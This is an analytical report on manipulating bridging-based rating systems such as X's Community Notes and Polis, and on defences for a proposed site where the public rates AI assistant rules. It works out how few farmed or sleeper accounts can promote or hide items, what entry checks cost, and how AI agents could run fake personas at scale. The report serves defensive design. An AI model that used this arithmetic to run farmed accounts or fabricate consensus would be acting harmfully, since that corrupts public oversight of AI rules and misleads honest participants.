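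These figures describe only the core scoring model. X adds other safeguards, including a check for accounts that repeatedly give the same notes similar ratings and a comparison with ratings that X requested from selected people. The calculation also includes no new ratings from anyone but the attacker, who may have to outvote honest raters who arrive once a note is visible. A real attack on X would therefore probably need more accounts than the table shows.

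Other simplifications may make the reported minimum too high for the core model. The one-rating-at-a-time shortcut can miss a combination that needs fewer accounts. The calculation also assumes that every added account has average leniency, but a "helpful" rating counts for more when it comes from an account with a record of harsh ratings, because that account has a lower baseline.

Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author was an intern on the same team, so they have a reason to present X's fixes favourably. This matters less for the measurements of the core model, which do not make X look good and which outsiders can repeat with the public code and data. The paper was peer reviewed and appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

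### When "not helpful" raises a score

In rare cases, the scoring model raises an item's agreement score after a "not helpful" rating, which can mislead anyone who investigates a suspicious result.

When a note's raters are all close to −0.5 and all call it helpful, the model draws a line through that one cluster and takes the line's height at zero. If a rater at −1, further out on the same side, then calls the note not helpful, that rating pulls down the left end of the line. The cluster holds the line in place near −0.5, so the right end rises, which raises the height at zero.

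A "not helpful" rating can noticeably raise a note's score if it comes from an account on the same side as the "helpful" raters but further from the center. Take a note with 69 ratings, about the average on X, all "helpful" and all from accounts at −0.5. With the penalties X's developers published, 0.15 on the intercept and 0.03 on the position, the note's score is about 0.28. One "not helpful" rating from an account at −1 raises it to about 0.33, while a "helpful" rating from the same account would raise it only to about 0.29.

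A negative rating can raise an item's score only when the existing raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new rater is further out in the same direction. Selvam and colleagues call this property arguably undesirable, which seems mild given that people assume a negative rating counts against an item. An investigator who looks only at the accounts that rated a suspicious item helpful could miss one that raised its score by rating it down. Recalculating the score without each account in turn is safer, because it shows which accounts mattered.

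### Why a minimum from each side adds little

An obvious remedy is to require some "helpful" ratings from both sides before an item can pass. X requires at least four from raters with positive positions and at least four from raters with negative ones, and sometimes more. This rule handles the seesaw problem well, because a note that only one side has rated cannot pass wherever the line falls. It also stops notes from passing by luck on very few ratings.

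The rule does much less against farmed accounts, because the attacker has already prepared accounts on both sides. The five fake restrictors in the supplement example already satisfy a minimum of four. If two farmed ratings would have got an item through under the core model, the attacker now has to find two more. Selvam and colleagues therefore treat the rule as adding at most a small constant to the number of ratings needed.

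A higher minimum would force the attacker to farm more accounts, but it would also delay honest proposals. If the rules site required 20 "helpful" ratings from each camp, a supplement company could farm 20 accounts, while a sensible proposal on an obscure subject might wait months for 20 real restrictors to notice it.

The company could instead require a minimum share of support, such as half of all ratings from each camp. This would improve on a fixed number because the attacker would need more accounts as more real members took part. But the agreement score already works much like this. In the hand calculation, a proposal with unanimous support in one camp needs 48% support in the other. Both rules depend on which camp the accounts appear to belong to, and the attacker chose that when building their histories.

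### Hiding an item can be easier than promoting one

An attacker may want to remove a rule that both camps rate well. Suppose 20 members of each camp have rated a proposal that requires the assistant to mention known side effects, and 16 in one camp and 14 in the other like it. Its score under the simplified scoring rule is 0.41. Two more "not helpful" ratings lower the score to about 0.37 or 0.38, whichever camp the two accounts appear to come from.

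The company can therefore use any accounts with standing on the site, including ones with an openly partisan record. To promote the supplement rule, by contrast, it needed accounts that passed as opponents.

Hiding an item also has advantages after the attack. A hidden item gets less attention than a visible one, so fewer people are likely to reverse the result. Since most proposals never pass, one more failure is unlikely to make anyone suspicious.

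Selvam and colleagues ran their calculation in reverse on notes above the threshold and found that a handful of ratings could push many of them below it. X provides some protection by letting certain notes keep their status until they fall below 0.39 rather than 0.40. Raters can also attach a reason to a rating, and if enough of them report missing or unreliable sources, X raises the note's threshold to 0.50. This safeguard may help attackers, since a group that agreed on its reasons as well as its ratings might need fewer accounts to remove a note's status.

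*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* examines how notes get hidden across a whole system. Real data don't show which notes deserve to pass or which raters are sincere, so the researchers simulated 20,000 notes of known quality and about 1.84 million ratings from 10,750 raters. They matched the mix of ratings, and the number per note and per rater, to the real data. Then they ran X's open-source code on the simulated data and compared its decisions with the notes' known quality.

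Even in the baseline case, where every rater was honest, the model failed to publish roughly 30% to 40% of helpful notes, and a similar share of the notes it did publish were unhelpful. Sparse ratings seem to be a large part of the reason. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, the model missed only 1.3% of helpful notes.

The researchers then made some raters hostile. In one set of simulations, these raters marked down every helpful note and rated the rest normally. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system stopped publishing any helpful notes. In another set, hostile raters marked down only helpful notes that leaned one way politically. Suppressing all of those notes took about 20% of raters and did not affect notes that leaned the other way. When honest raters were polarised, or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90%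 of the targeted notes.

These percentages look far less alarming than "fewer than ten ratings", but they measure a broader attack. The simulated raters were trying to suppress every helpful note with a given political lean, while Selvam and colleagues calculated how many ratings it takes to move one note. The simulated notes had 92 ratings on average, so 20% of raters comes to about 18 hostile ratings per note. A firm that cares about one rule needs only to supply enough of the ratings on that rule, not to recruit a fifth of the site's members.

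X filters out raters whose ratings too rarely match the final outcomes, but this did not prevent the breakdown. The filter caught most hostile raters when there were few of them. Above the critical share, hostile raters decided the outcomes, so their ratings matched and the filter kept them. When they attacked only one political side, most of the people the filter removed were honest. An operator therefore can't tell from the number of accounts removed whether the filter is removing the right ones.

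The November 2025 version of the study is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. Its hostile raters were simpler than a patient attacker, because the simulation assigned them at random and gave them no time to farm reputation. The simulation included the filter but not X's other safeguards. The share of unhelpful notes that got published barely changed, but the hostile raters never tried to promote a bad note, so this result doesn't show how hard promotion would be. The case that hiding notes is easier than promoting them has to rest on the arithmetic and on the way visibility attracts raters.

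### The same weakness in Polis

If this problem were limited to the line-fitting model, an operator could switch to another bridging method. Polis is a good test of this because it measures agreement quite differently. It is open-source software in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements that other participants wrote. Governments in Taiwan and elsewhere have used it for public consultations. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) reports that Anthropic also used it with about a thousand US adults to draft a foundational document for language models.

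Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and sorts them into between two and five opinion groups. For each statement it then estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree, and multiplies the estimates together. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the estimate for one group as:

(1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who voted)

The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted and keep a few early votes from making it extreme. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that multiplying is meant to stop large groups from outvoting small ones. One small group that unites against a statement can keep the score low even if everyone else supports the statement.

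Suppose a larger group has cast 50 votes on a statement, 40 of them in agreement, and a smaller group has cast 20 votes, with 5 in agreement. The score is:

(41/52) × (6/22) ≈ 0.22

Ten farmed accounts in the smaller group now agree with the statement:

(41/52) × (16/32) ≈ 0.39

The same ten accounts in the larger group would have left the score at about 0.22. Under a plain vote count, agreement would have risen much less, from 64% to 69%. Multiplying protects the smaller group from the larger one but makes each vote in the smaller group more valuable to an attacker. If the smaller group had cast 200 votes, still with 25% in agreement, ten farmed accounts would have raised the score only from about 0.20 to 0.23.

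Changing the formula doesn't remove the problem. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses the lower of two groups' agreement rates as its bridging score and finds that this closely tracks Polis's product. In the example, the ten accounts would double that score, from 25% to 50%. Any method that infers groups from behaviour and then rewards support from the reluctant group is vulnerable to the same attack. Asking people which group they belong to would not help, since lying on a form takes less effort than building a rating history.

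Unlike Community Notes, Polis uses the score to rank statements in a report, with no fixed threshold, so an attack changes what the organisers read first. Polis also chooses which statement to show next, partly at random, so an attacker can't go straight to the target. But participants can vote for as long as they like, so the target will soon come up if the list of statements is short.

An account can also acquire a viewpoint much faster. Polis drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, but an account can cast all seven votes in one consultation on the same afternoon. Community Notes keeps accounts with few ratings near the middle of its line, whereas Polis corrects for that pull by moving them outwards. The formula that Small and colleagues give multiplies an account's distance from the centre by about 3.8 if it has voted on 7 statements out of 100, though they concede that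 the correction may be too aggressive early on. A site that used Polis's method in an always-on system would therefore give new accounts a clear viewpoint almost at once, so an attacker would have less need to farm slowly.

Hiding agreement may be especially easy if the farmed accounts form a group of their own. For example, a statement scores about 0.61 if 40 of 50 people in one group and 16 of 20 in the other agree with it. If ten hostile accounts join the smaller group and disagree, the score falls to 0.42. If the software instead puts the ten in a third group, the score falls to 0.05. Whether it does so depends on how distinctly the ten vote and how it groups everyone else. If a small new group appears and blocks a popular statement, organisers should check who is in it before they report that the public is divided.

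Checking afterwards whether farmed accounts changed a result is hard. Gelauff studied 119 Polis consultations and found that the exported votes are not enough to reproduce the groups that Polis reported, because the software starts each new grouping from the previous one. An auditor who deletes suspicious accounts and regroups the rest may therefore see the results change even if those accounts had no effect. To isolate their effect, the auditor should first regroup the complete data with a method that gives the same answer every time, then delete the accounts and run it again. Gelauff recommends that organisers do their own analysis once a consultation closes. An always-on site never closes, so its operator would need to save a copy of the votes and groups each time a result takes effect.

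## Setting the price of entry: account age, identity checks and automation

If ten well-placed ratings can push a proposal over the threshold, its safety depends partly on how hard it is to get ten accounts. The company behind the rules site determines much of that difficulty with its first decision, whom to let in. Entry rules also burden honest members, and anyone who stays away because of them can't help outvote an attacker.

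### What ten ratings cost

Selvam and colleagues model the cost of manipulating a single note as:

C = c_m + n_v · n_a · c_a + n_v · c_v

The first term, c_m, is the one-time cost of training software to predict how the scoring model will place a note. The note needs n_v ratings, and the attacker must hold n_a accounts for each one. Creating and maintaining one eligible account costs c_a, and casting one rating costs c_v.

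On X the prediction software is almost free, because X publishes its code and data and processing the text of every note costs at most $20. Any account can rate any note, so n_a is 1. X requires a phone number from a trusted carrier, and a cheap prepaid plan costs about $3 a month. A rating takes perhaps ten seconds, or five cents at California's minimum wage. Ten ratings therefore cost:

$0 + (10 × 1 × $3) + (10 × $0.05) = $30.50

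Nearly all of this is the cost of the accounts. The estimate is low because it covers only one month of phone service and the ten final ratings. In the study's simulation, each account first cast 100 ratings to acquire its position. At five cents each, those ratings would add $50 for ten accounts, which is more than the phone plans cost. The total would still be only about $80.

Entry rules raise c_a, but an operator could also try to raise the other terms. Selvam and colleagues think X could raise c_m only by publishing less, which would also hinder outside auditors. CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to screen out software) raise c_v but slow honest raters, and a higher threshold raises n_v but delays good notes. Checking scores against a random 1% of raters would raise n_a to 100 and the price about a hundredfold.

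### Waiting and reuse

The $30.50 estimate leaves out patience, but simple arithmetic can add it. If the site admits only accounts that are at least six months old, an attacker has to hold ten accounts for six months, which costs 10 × 6 × $3 = $180. If those accounts then push 20 items, the cost is $9 an item. The table extends this to longer waits, and none of its figures are measurements:

| Months held before the attack | Cost per item if used on 1 item | On 5 items | On 20 items |
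|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $180 | $36 | $9 |
| 12 | $360 | $72 | $18 |
| 24 | $720 | $144 | $36 |

An attacker who waits two years and hits 20 items spends as much time waiting per item as one who waits six months and hits five. Doubling the waiting period only doubles the wait per item, but if the operator catches the accounts after their first attack, an attacker who planned to hit 20 items has waited 20 times as long per item as planned.

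The $9 figure assumes that the attacker uses the accounts on all 20 items before the next phone bill. At one item a month, the bills continue and the cost over 20 items rises to $39 each. But working quickly is also risky, because the accounts' joint ratings pile up in a short time. X also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, which could eventually exclude accounts that an attacker uses heavily.

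If a site checks phone numbers only at sign-up, the attacker can cancel the phone plans after the first month and wait for free. Waiting becomes expensive only if the operator finds and removes fake accounts in the meantime. If the operator removes 20% of them each month, an attacker who wants ten left after six months must start with about 38 and spend about $420. Having ten left after a year requires starting with about 146 and spending about $2,030, almost five times as much.

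Governments and many firms could easily pay any of these sums. Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on its FCC campaign, which at $18 per account would maintain about 233,000 accounts for six months. An entry price mainly stops people with little money or little interest in the result.

### Why newcomers have to bear some cost

Free entry would still be a mistake. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a community whose members meet at random and can cooperate or cheat each time. If new names are free and the community treats newcomers as well as members in good standing, a cheat can escape a bad reputation by coming back under a new name. The community therefore has to treat newcomers worse for a while, even though most of them are honest. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues, and show that no other arrangement does much better while names are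 free. The alternatives are to charge for names or to give each person a name they can't replace.

Dues work because a member who has paid them has something to lose. They would deter a manufacturer that expects to lose its accounts after one attack on the rules site and to pay for new ones before the next, but they do much less to deter a manufacturer that expects nobody to notice the attack.

Higher dues can also backfire by driving away honest raters. In the supplement example, the company needed 47 farmed accounts, at $18 each, to outweigh 50 restrictors who all disliked its proposal, for a total of $846. If a stricter identity check doubles the cost of an account to $36 and half the restrictors don't bother to complete it, only 25 honest ratings count against the proposal. The company then needs 24 farmed accounts, which cost $864, just $18 more than before.

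### What different entry rules cost

Entry rules differ in what an attacker has to supply and in which honest people they keep out:

| Entry rule | What an attacker needs for each account | What it costs honest members |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum account age | Time, or an older account from a seller | New members can't rate at first |
| Verified phone number | A number, at about $3 a month | Little, unless the site rejects their carrier |
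| Payment | The fee and a way to pay it | The fee, which matters most to poorer members |
| Government identity | A document, real or forged | Privacy, and exclusion of people without documents |
| Proof of personhood | A different living person | Enrolment, and trust in whoever runs the check |
| Random admission from a waiting list | Several applications for each place | A wait of unpredictable length |

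A minimum account age is hardest on people who join because a proposal has just begun to affect them. Patients who learn this week that a proposal concerns their medicine can't rate it for half a year, while the firm that wrote it had plenty of time to prepare.

A $5 entry fee adds only $50 to the cost of ten accounts. The payment details may be more useful to a defender than the money, because ten accounts that paid with one card are easy to connect, although prepaid cards make this harder. The site could instead take a deposit and keep it if it bans the member. This is easier on honest members, who can get their money back, but an attacker who isn't caught can too.

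Checking government ID comes closest to the trusted central authority that Douceur thought necessary. Private firms would find it much harder to invent people, but a government that wants to manipulate the site can issue documents to people who don't exist. The site could refuse documents from countries it distrusts, but that would shut out their honest citizens. Identity records also endanger members if they leak. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in its March 2026 opinion *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that data about who takes part may reveal political opinions and put contributors at risk in repressive countries.

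Proof of personhood is a check that each account belongs to a different living person, and it need not reveal who that person is. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes a digital credential that an issuer gives to each person at most once. The holder can use it to show a website that they are a real person, and neither the website nor the issuer can trace what they do from one site to another. On the rules site, the credential could give each person one lasting pseudonym, so a banned member couldn't return under a new name. The limit applies to each issuer separately, so if the site accepted credentials from five issuers and couldn't match them, one person might open five accounts.

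Even a perfect identity credential would not stop a firm with 500 employees from mounting an attack that needs only ten accounts, because ten of its employees could each verify an account as a real person. The credential would help much more when changing a proposal's rating takes hundreds of accounts.

Meta requires its contributors to be over 18, to have an account more than six months old with no severe violations, and to have either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication (a second login step). Meta told the Oversight Board that requiring a unique phone number would deter fake accounts. But two-factor authentication can also run through a free app, so unless Meta requires a phone number in that case too, contributors may be able to avoid the $3 cost that the rule was supposed to impose.

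Meta also admits eligible people from a waiting list gradually and at random, which is an easy and underrated precaution. Suppose the rules site admits one applicant in five before the vote an attacker is targeting. The attacker then needs about 50 eligible accounts to get ten admitted, and holding 50 accounts for six months costs $900, compared with $180 for ten. Honest applicants wait longer, but they don't have to hand over documents.

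### Accounts for sale or rent

Age and identity rules encourage a market in accounts that already meet them. An attacker can either build an account or buy one, so the cheaper option sets c_a. A seller who opens new accounts every month will always have some that are six months old. At the estimated $3 a month, each costs $18 to hold that long. If the site raises the minimum age to a year, the seller's cost per account rises to $36, but the buyer still doesn't have to wait.

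The advertised price of an old social media account is a poor guide to the cost of attacking a rating site. The seller may offer only age and a verified phone number, but the attacker also needs permission to rate and a suitable rater position. The seller may also take the account back or sell it twice. An operator that finds accounts for its own site on sale should use their price in the cost model instead of the price of a phone plan.

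Renting an account from a real member is harder to prevent. The member keeps the phone, the documents and the credential, passes every later check, and follows the renter's instructions on a few proposals. A personhood credential cannot prevent this, because the account belongs to a separate, real person.

The most useful effect of proof of personhood may be that it forces an attacker who would have bought phone numbers to recruit people, who might report the attack. If each member approached has a 5% chance of reporting the offer (an invented figure) and members decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 40% with ten members and about 91% with 47. A reward for reporting such offers would strengthen this effect.

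### What AI agents change

Farming reputation on a rating site takes little labour. At ten seconds a rating, 100 ratings from each of ten accounts take less than three hours in total, so automation saves little time in a small attack. For 1,000 accounts, it would save nearly 280 hours.

AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) help attackers more where accounts have to talk to other members. If members of the rules site write proposals, defend their ratings or vouch for newcomers, an attacker has to give each persona a history and keep it consistent for months. Doing that for 50 personas once took a staff of writers. A language model can do much of this work by keeping notes on each persona and writing in its voice, so interviews and personal recommendations become less reliable as entry checks.

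Claims about how well agents could do this covertly are still mostly forecasts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), an early version of a paper in *Science*, describes groups of AI agents that could coordinate without human direction, infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. It calls this an emerging threat whose effect is "not predetermined". *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about Africa, presents a swarm that gains credibility over time as "a plausible scenario", but it cites Schroeder and colleagues for this, so it adds little independent support.

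The paper on Africa also suggests that an operator could make a persona look like a member of a particular community by combining names, profile pictures, accents, religious symbols and political memories. These details might fool people in that community, but they don't directly affect a bridging score.

In its March opinion, the Oversight Board warned that AI, and agents in particular, would make it easier to create and manage accounts at scale. It recommended that Meta initially keep Community Notes out of countries with a history of large disinformation networks. Meta said it had found no gaming of its program so far. The Board had no detailed performance data and couldn't tell whether Meta's safeguards were adequate, so its warning is an informed judgement about risk. In its June reply, *Community Notes PAO*, Meta promised to update the Board on its criteria for expansion but announced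 no new checks on contributors.

The evidence is better for some of the abilities such an attack would need. Selvam and colleagues showed in simulation that software can choose ratings that give accounts the positions an attacker wants. A Clemson University study, *digital yard signs*, documented a bot network that took sides in the 2024 US presidential campaign and at least five Senate races. The bots replied in real users' threads, which guaranteed them some views, but they attracted few likes or reposts. None of this work shows agents farming rater positions on a live site for months without detection.

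### What AI note writers show

X provides a more direct test of whether software can earn standing, because it has let people submit AI-written notes since July 2025. In *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain that an AI writer must pass automated checks on its notes to be admitted, including whether their links work and whether they contain harassment. The number of notes it may then submit depends on how often its earlier ones succeeded. Human raters still decide which notes appear, and Selvam and colleagues report that no Community Notes product offers a public interface for submitting ratings automatically.

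Indicator found that eight AI writers wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The think tank R Street, in a study that probably covers earlier months, found that AI writers produced 7.4% of all notes but 13.9% of visible ones. The Columbia Journalism Review found that raters judged AI notes helpful about as often as human ones. It also found basic errors in some AI notes, including one that called Donald Trump a private citizen during his second term, but raters kept these notes from appearing.

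This is strong evidence that software can build and keep a good record with real raters. These automated writers work openly and with X's permission, so their success doesn't show that a hidden network would survive. But the operator of a rating system can no longer assume that a long record of useful contributions took a person months of work.

It can also be hard to tell who runs the accounts. In May, Indicator described the AI writers as anonymous and attributed their growing power to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". In October, Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda and had built an AI note writer of her own, reported that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. The reports are five months apart and may concern different bots, but anyone who assumed the six were independent would have counted one operator six times. An auditor who made the same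 mistake about raters could miss a Sybil attack.

AI writers can make farmed accounts more valuable even if software never casts a rating. Miller and colleagues treat raters' attention as the scarce resource. Suppose the restrictors on the rules site cast 400 ratings a month across 20 proposals. Each proposal gets 20 of their ratings, and one that they all dislike needs 19 farmed accounts to pass. If AI writers raise the number of proposals to 80, each gets only five ratings from restrictors, and five farmed accounts are enough. An attacker could therefore flood the site with proposals, so the company needs to limit who can write as well as who can rate.

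Meta does not plan to accept notes from AI writers. A contributor may use AI to draft a note, but a person must submit it. This policy would be hard to enforce against someone who copies every note from a chatbot.

### Which entry rules wear out

Age rules become much less effective once an attacker has built up a stock of accounts. A new six-month rule delays everyone for the first six months. After that, an attacker who has opened ten accounts every month gets ten more eligible accounts each month. The company could instead admit only accounts that existed before it announced the rule, but that would exclude every future member and make the older accounts more valuable to sellers.

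CAPTCHAs, writing tests and online interviews weaken as AI improves, because they rely on tasks that software does badly. Checks of uploaded identity documents also weaken as fake images get better. In-person document checks are less affected, but they cost more and exclude people who live far from an office. Phone numbers can get cheaper, so the company should look up the current price at least once a year instead of relying on the $3 estimate.

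The limit of one credential per person should hold up better against AI if enrolment requires a physical check, since software can't appear in person. But AI makes rented credentials more useful, because one attacker can use agents to run hundreds of rented accounts at once, without the owners having to follow instructions. Requiring owners to renew their credentials periodically would make renting less convenient, but it wouldn't stop owners who are willing to renew.

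Fees don't become less effective as AI improves, but they never stopped wealthy attackers. Random admission also stays fairly effective, because an attacker can buy more chances but can't choose which accounts get in or when.

The rules site could reasonably start with random admission and a phone check that the company repeats a few times a year. This would be a small burden for most honest members and would force an attacker to keep paying for more accounts than the attack needs. A personhood credential might be justified for rules that affect millions of users, if people without one had another way to take part. Government identity checks would be hard to justify, because they put honest members' privacy at risk and work worst against the governments that can most easily afford an attack.

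## Deciding how reputation is earned, limited and lost

Once the company behind the rules site has decided who may rate, it must decide how much each account's ratings count. It can weight all ratings equally or make members earn their influence. If they earn it, the company must choose where newcomers start, how high anyone can rise, how long old ratings matter and how to penalize misuse. These choices are difficult because a sleeper account has a good record until someone uses it to manipulate ratings.

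### What Community Notes contributors have to earn

Contributors need a Rating Impact of five before they can write notes. This rule originally applied only to newcomers, but BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* reports that Community Notes later extended it to everyone and said it had clearly improved the average note. Twitter also warned that contributors whose notes repeatedly ended up "not helpful" could temporarily lose the ability to write them. Social Media Today quotes the company's explanation that a contributor's Rating Impact rises when they rate a note before it has a status, so copying a verdict that is already public does not raise it.

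New contributors can rate from the start, but their ratings don't fully count until they have a record. An older page of the program's documentation, Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, gives the formula for that record:

rater helpfulness = (s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of valid ratings the contributor has made, and s is the number of those that matched the note's final status. The penalty term h counts the notes that the contributor rated helpful but other raters strongly agreed were abusive. A contributor's ratings enter the second round of scoring only if the contributor has made at least ten and has a score of at least 0.66. X may have changed these figures since.

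A rating is valid only if the contributor made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note first got a status. This stops people from building a record by rating old notes whose results they can look up. The penalty for abuse is severe. A contributor with 80 matches out of 100 has a score of 0.80, which falls to 0.70 after one abusive note and 0.60 after two.

But the formula lets an attacker cast many manipulative ratings without losing influence. An account with 66 matches in 100 valid ratings has the same influence as one with 100 matches, so a third of its ratings can go against the outcome without penalty. A rating is also valid only if the note ends up "helpful" or "not helpful", and most notes never get either status. If farmed accounts keep a good note from getting a status, the ratings they used to do it don't count against them.

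### Equal or earned weight

Continuous weights would avoid the sudden jump at 0.66. Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization, which Goyal and colleagues proposed in April 2026, gives each rater a weight ρ_u that multiplies the agreement score i_n.

To find the weight, the software subtracts from each of the account's past ratings the part that μ, leniency and viewpoint explain. It then checks how closely the remainder, d_un, follows the agreement scores of the notes:

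ρ_u = max(0, (Σ i_n · d_un + λ) / (Σ i_n² + λ))

The sums cover every note the account has rated. The constant λ, about 2.2 in the study's data, pulls the weight towards 1 when the account has rated few notes. The software fits the rest of the model, updates the weights, and repeats this five times.

Suppose a member of the rules site has rated 100 proposals, half with an agreement score of 0.3 and half with −0.3, so that Σ i_n² is 9. If the member's remainders equal those scores exactly, the weight is (9 + 2.2) / (9 + 2.2) = 1. If the remainders are unrelated to the scores, the weight is 2.2 / 11.2, or about 0.20. A member who reacts to good and bad proposals 1.5 times as strongly as in the first case gets a weight of about 1.40.

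Goyal and colleagues fitted the model to about 45 million ratings by 412,381 raters on 365,431 notes, all from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The median weight was 1.01. The lowest 1% of raters had weights of 0.48 or less, and the highest 1% had 1.45 or more. On busy notes, the method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy. That would matter on the rules site, where proposals with few ratings are the easiest to attack.

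Nobody knows the true quality of the notes, so the accuracy figure comes from comparing each model's early estimates with its own later ones. A model that settled quickly on the wrong answer would also do well. The study therefore also used simulated notes of known quality, and the weighted model's errors on these were smaller at every share of bad raters tested.

The weight is only worth using if it measures something lasting about a rater. To check this, Goyal and colleagues randomly split each rater's history in half and estimated the rater's sensitivity to quality from each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 among those with 20 to 50. On a new site whose members have each rated 30 proposals, differences in weight would largely reflect noise.

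A simpler scheme, giving more weight to raters whose ratings the model predicts well, favours committed partisans because they are the easiest to predict. When Goyal and colleagues calculated such a weight, it rose sharply with how extreme a rater was. It would also favour a farmed account that always rates the way one camp does.

### Crude attackers and established ones

Goyal and colleagues tested the method against two kinds of attack, with very different results. In the crude attack, they replaced the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 real raters so that a third voted purely by political side, a third voted at random, and a third rated everything helpful. The weights separated these raters from honest ones well, with an AUC of about 0.96, which means that a randomly chosen honest rater had a higher weight than a randomly chosen attacker about 96% of the time.

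In the targeted attack, the attackers kept their real histories. The researchers formed 100 groups of 10 to 80 raters who leaned the same way and had at least 50 past ratings each. Each group then marked down good notes from the other side, as many notes as it had members. The study measured how much less the targeted scores moved than under the standard model:

| Raters per group, and notes each one marked down | Reduction in squared movement | Approximate reduction in typical movement |
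|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2% | 4% |
| 20 | 28.9% | 16% |
| 40 | 38.8% | 22% |
| 80 | 31.4% | 17% |

The published range of 8% to 39% refers to squared movement, which makes the protection look larger than it is. The last column takes square roots to show how much less a typical score moved.

The targeted attack is much closer to a sleeper attack, because an account that has rated well for months misbehaves on only a few items. It differs in that the accounts' histories were sincere, the targets already had at least 200 ratings, and the attackers openly belonged to the side that would dislike the notes. The attackers never posed as opponents to promote a bad note, so the study doesn't show how well the weights would resist synthetic consensus.

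The method protects least when each attacker casts only ten bad ratings, because the weight depends on the account's whole history. If the member above, with 100 ratings and a weight of 1, rates ten good proposals 0.6 below what the account's leniency and viewpoint predict, the account's weight falls only to about 0.78. If the member does this to just one proposal, the weight stays at about 0.98. A firm using ten farmed accounts against one proposal needs only one bad rating from each.

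Goyal and colleagues warn that an attacker could farm a high weight and then use it on a few targets. They claim only that the method weakens common, crude attacks. It seems well worth having for that purpose, but the company shouldn't count it as a defence against patient attackers.

### Where a new account starts and how high it can rise

In this method, an account with no history has a weight of 1, the same as the average rater. A weight of 1.45 puts a rater in the top 1%, so farming reputation adds little weight. An attacker still has to farm reputation to become a rater.

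The alternative is to start everyone at zero and make them earn influence. Goyal and colleagues expect this to resist manipulation better but slow down results, especially for new notes. On the rules site, it could also help the attacker. Suppose a proposal about a medicine attracts 30 patients who joined this month and ten farmed accounts with a year of good ratings. The patients would outweigh the farmed accounts three to one if newcomers started at 1, but would have no influence if they started at zero.

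Starting newcomers at half weight would be a reasonable compromise if the site gets many throwaway accounts. The patients would then count as 15 ordinary raters, still more than the ten farmed accounts. A site that already screens new accounts well has less reason to discount newcomers at all.

A cap on weight is easier to justify. On a site that simply multiplies each rating by the account's weight, an attack that needs ten ordinary accounts needs seven with a weight of 1.5 but only two with a weight of 5. High weights therefore make farming worthwhile and leave investigators fewer accounts to link. A cap discards some information from excellent raters, but if weights are distributed as in the Community Notes data, a cap of 1.5 would affect fewer than one rater in a hundred.

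### How long a record should last

The company also has to decide how much old ratings matter. For a simple illustration, let an account's weight be its share of good ratings minus its share of bad ones. An attacker farms 500 good ratings and then casts ten bad ones. Under full history, the weight is (500 − 10) / 510, or 0.96. Now suppose instead that every older rating keeps 98% of its weight each time the account rates again:

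| Account's record | Full history | Older ratings keep 98% at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 500 good ratings | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Then 10 bad ones | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Then 50 good ones | 0.96 | 0.87 |

With decay, the account loses about nine times as much reputation for the same ten bad ratings. But it also recovers quickly, because the 50 good ratings it needs take about eight minutes at ten seconds each. An attacker who plans two attacks a few months apart could easily restore the account in between.

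Decay also makes a very long history less valuable. With a decay factor of 98% per rating, the latest 150 ratings hold about 95% of the total weight, so an account with 2,000 good ratings is hardly better than one with 150. This lowers the price of long-established accounts, but it also lets an attacker build a new one in less time.

Goyal and colleagues suggest decay as future work but have not tested it. They hope it would let people who once rated badly redeem themselves and would reward steady contributions over a reputation built once. The company could still let accounts recover, while slowing down the attacker, by allowing each account to regain only a little weight per week, however much it rates. Restoring weight for elapsed time alone would be a mistake, since sleeper accounts can wait with little effort.

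Another option is to let good ratings fade but keep every bad one forever. In the example, the account would fall to 0.61 and never rise above about 0.67. But so would a sincere member who had made ten mistakes spread evenly over 510 ratings. Everyone makes mistakes, so after a few years the longest-serving members would have the worst records. A permanent penalty makes more sense for proven misconduct, such as selling an account, than for ratings that turned out to be unpopular.

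If the site recalculates scores with current weights, an account that loses its standing also loses influence over proposals it has already rated. This doesn't help once the company has locked the result, so it should recalculate the weights just before it adopts a rule.

### Limiting harm by past help

The company could measure how much an account's ratings have improved the results, rather than whether they have usually been right, and limit the total harm the account can do to that amount. The influence limiter works this way. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarises the method and its proofs.

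The method was designed for a system that predicts what a particular user, or a group that gets identical recommendations, will like. Each time an account rates an item, the software records how far that rating moved the prediction. When the user later rates the item, the software checks whether the move brought the prediction closer to the user's own rating. The account gains influence over later predictions if it did and loses influence if it made the prediction worse.

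The operator chooses n, the number of fake accounts the system should withstand, and c, the total damage it will tolerate. Each account starts with an allowance of c/n. The most damage an account can do on any new item is this allowance plus the net good it has done so far. Suppose the operator chooses n = 100 and c = 1, so each account starts with 0.01. An account that has reduced prediction errors by 0.30 in total can then increase them by at most 0.31. If it does, its net damage is 0.01, and 100 such accounts can do a total net damage of 1.

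An attacker can therefore still farm an account and then use it against the site, but can never do more harm than the good the account's ratings have done, apart from the small allowance. This guarantee doesn't depend on how many raters are honest. Resnick and Sami also show that raters who want as much influence as possible do best by rating honestly.

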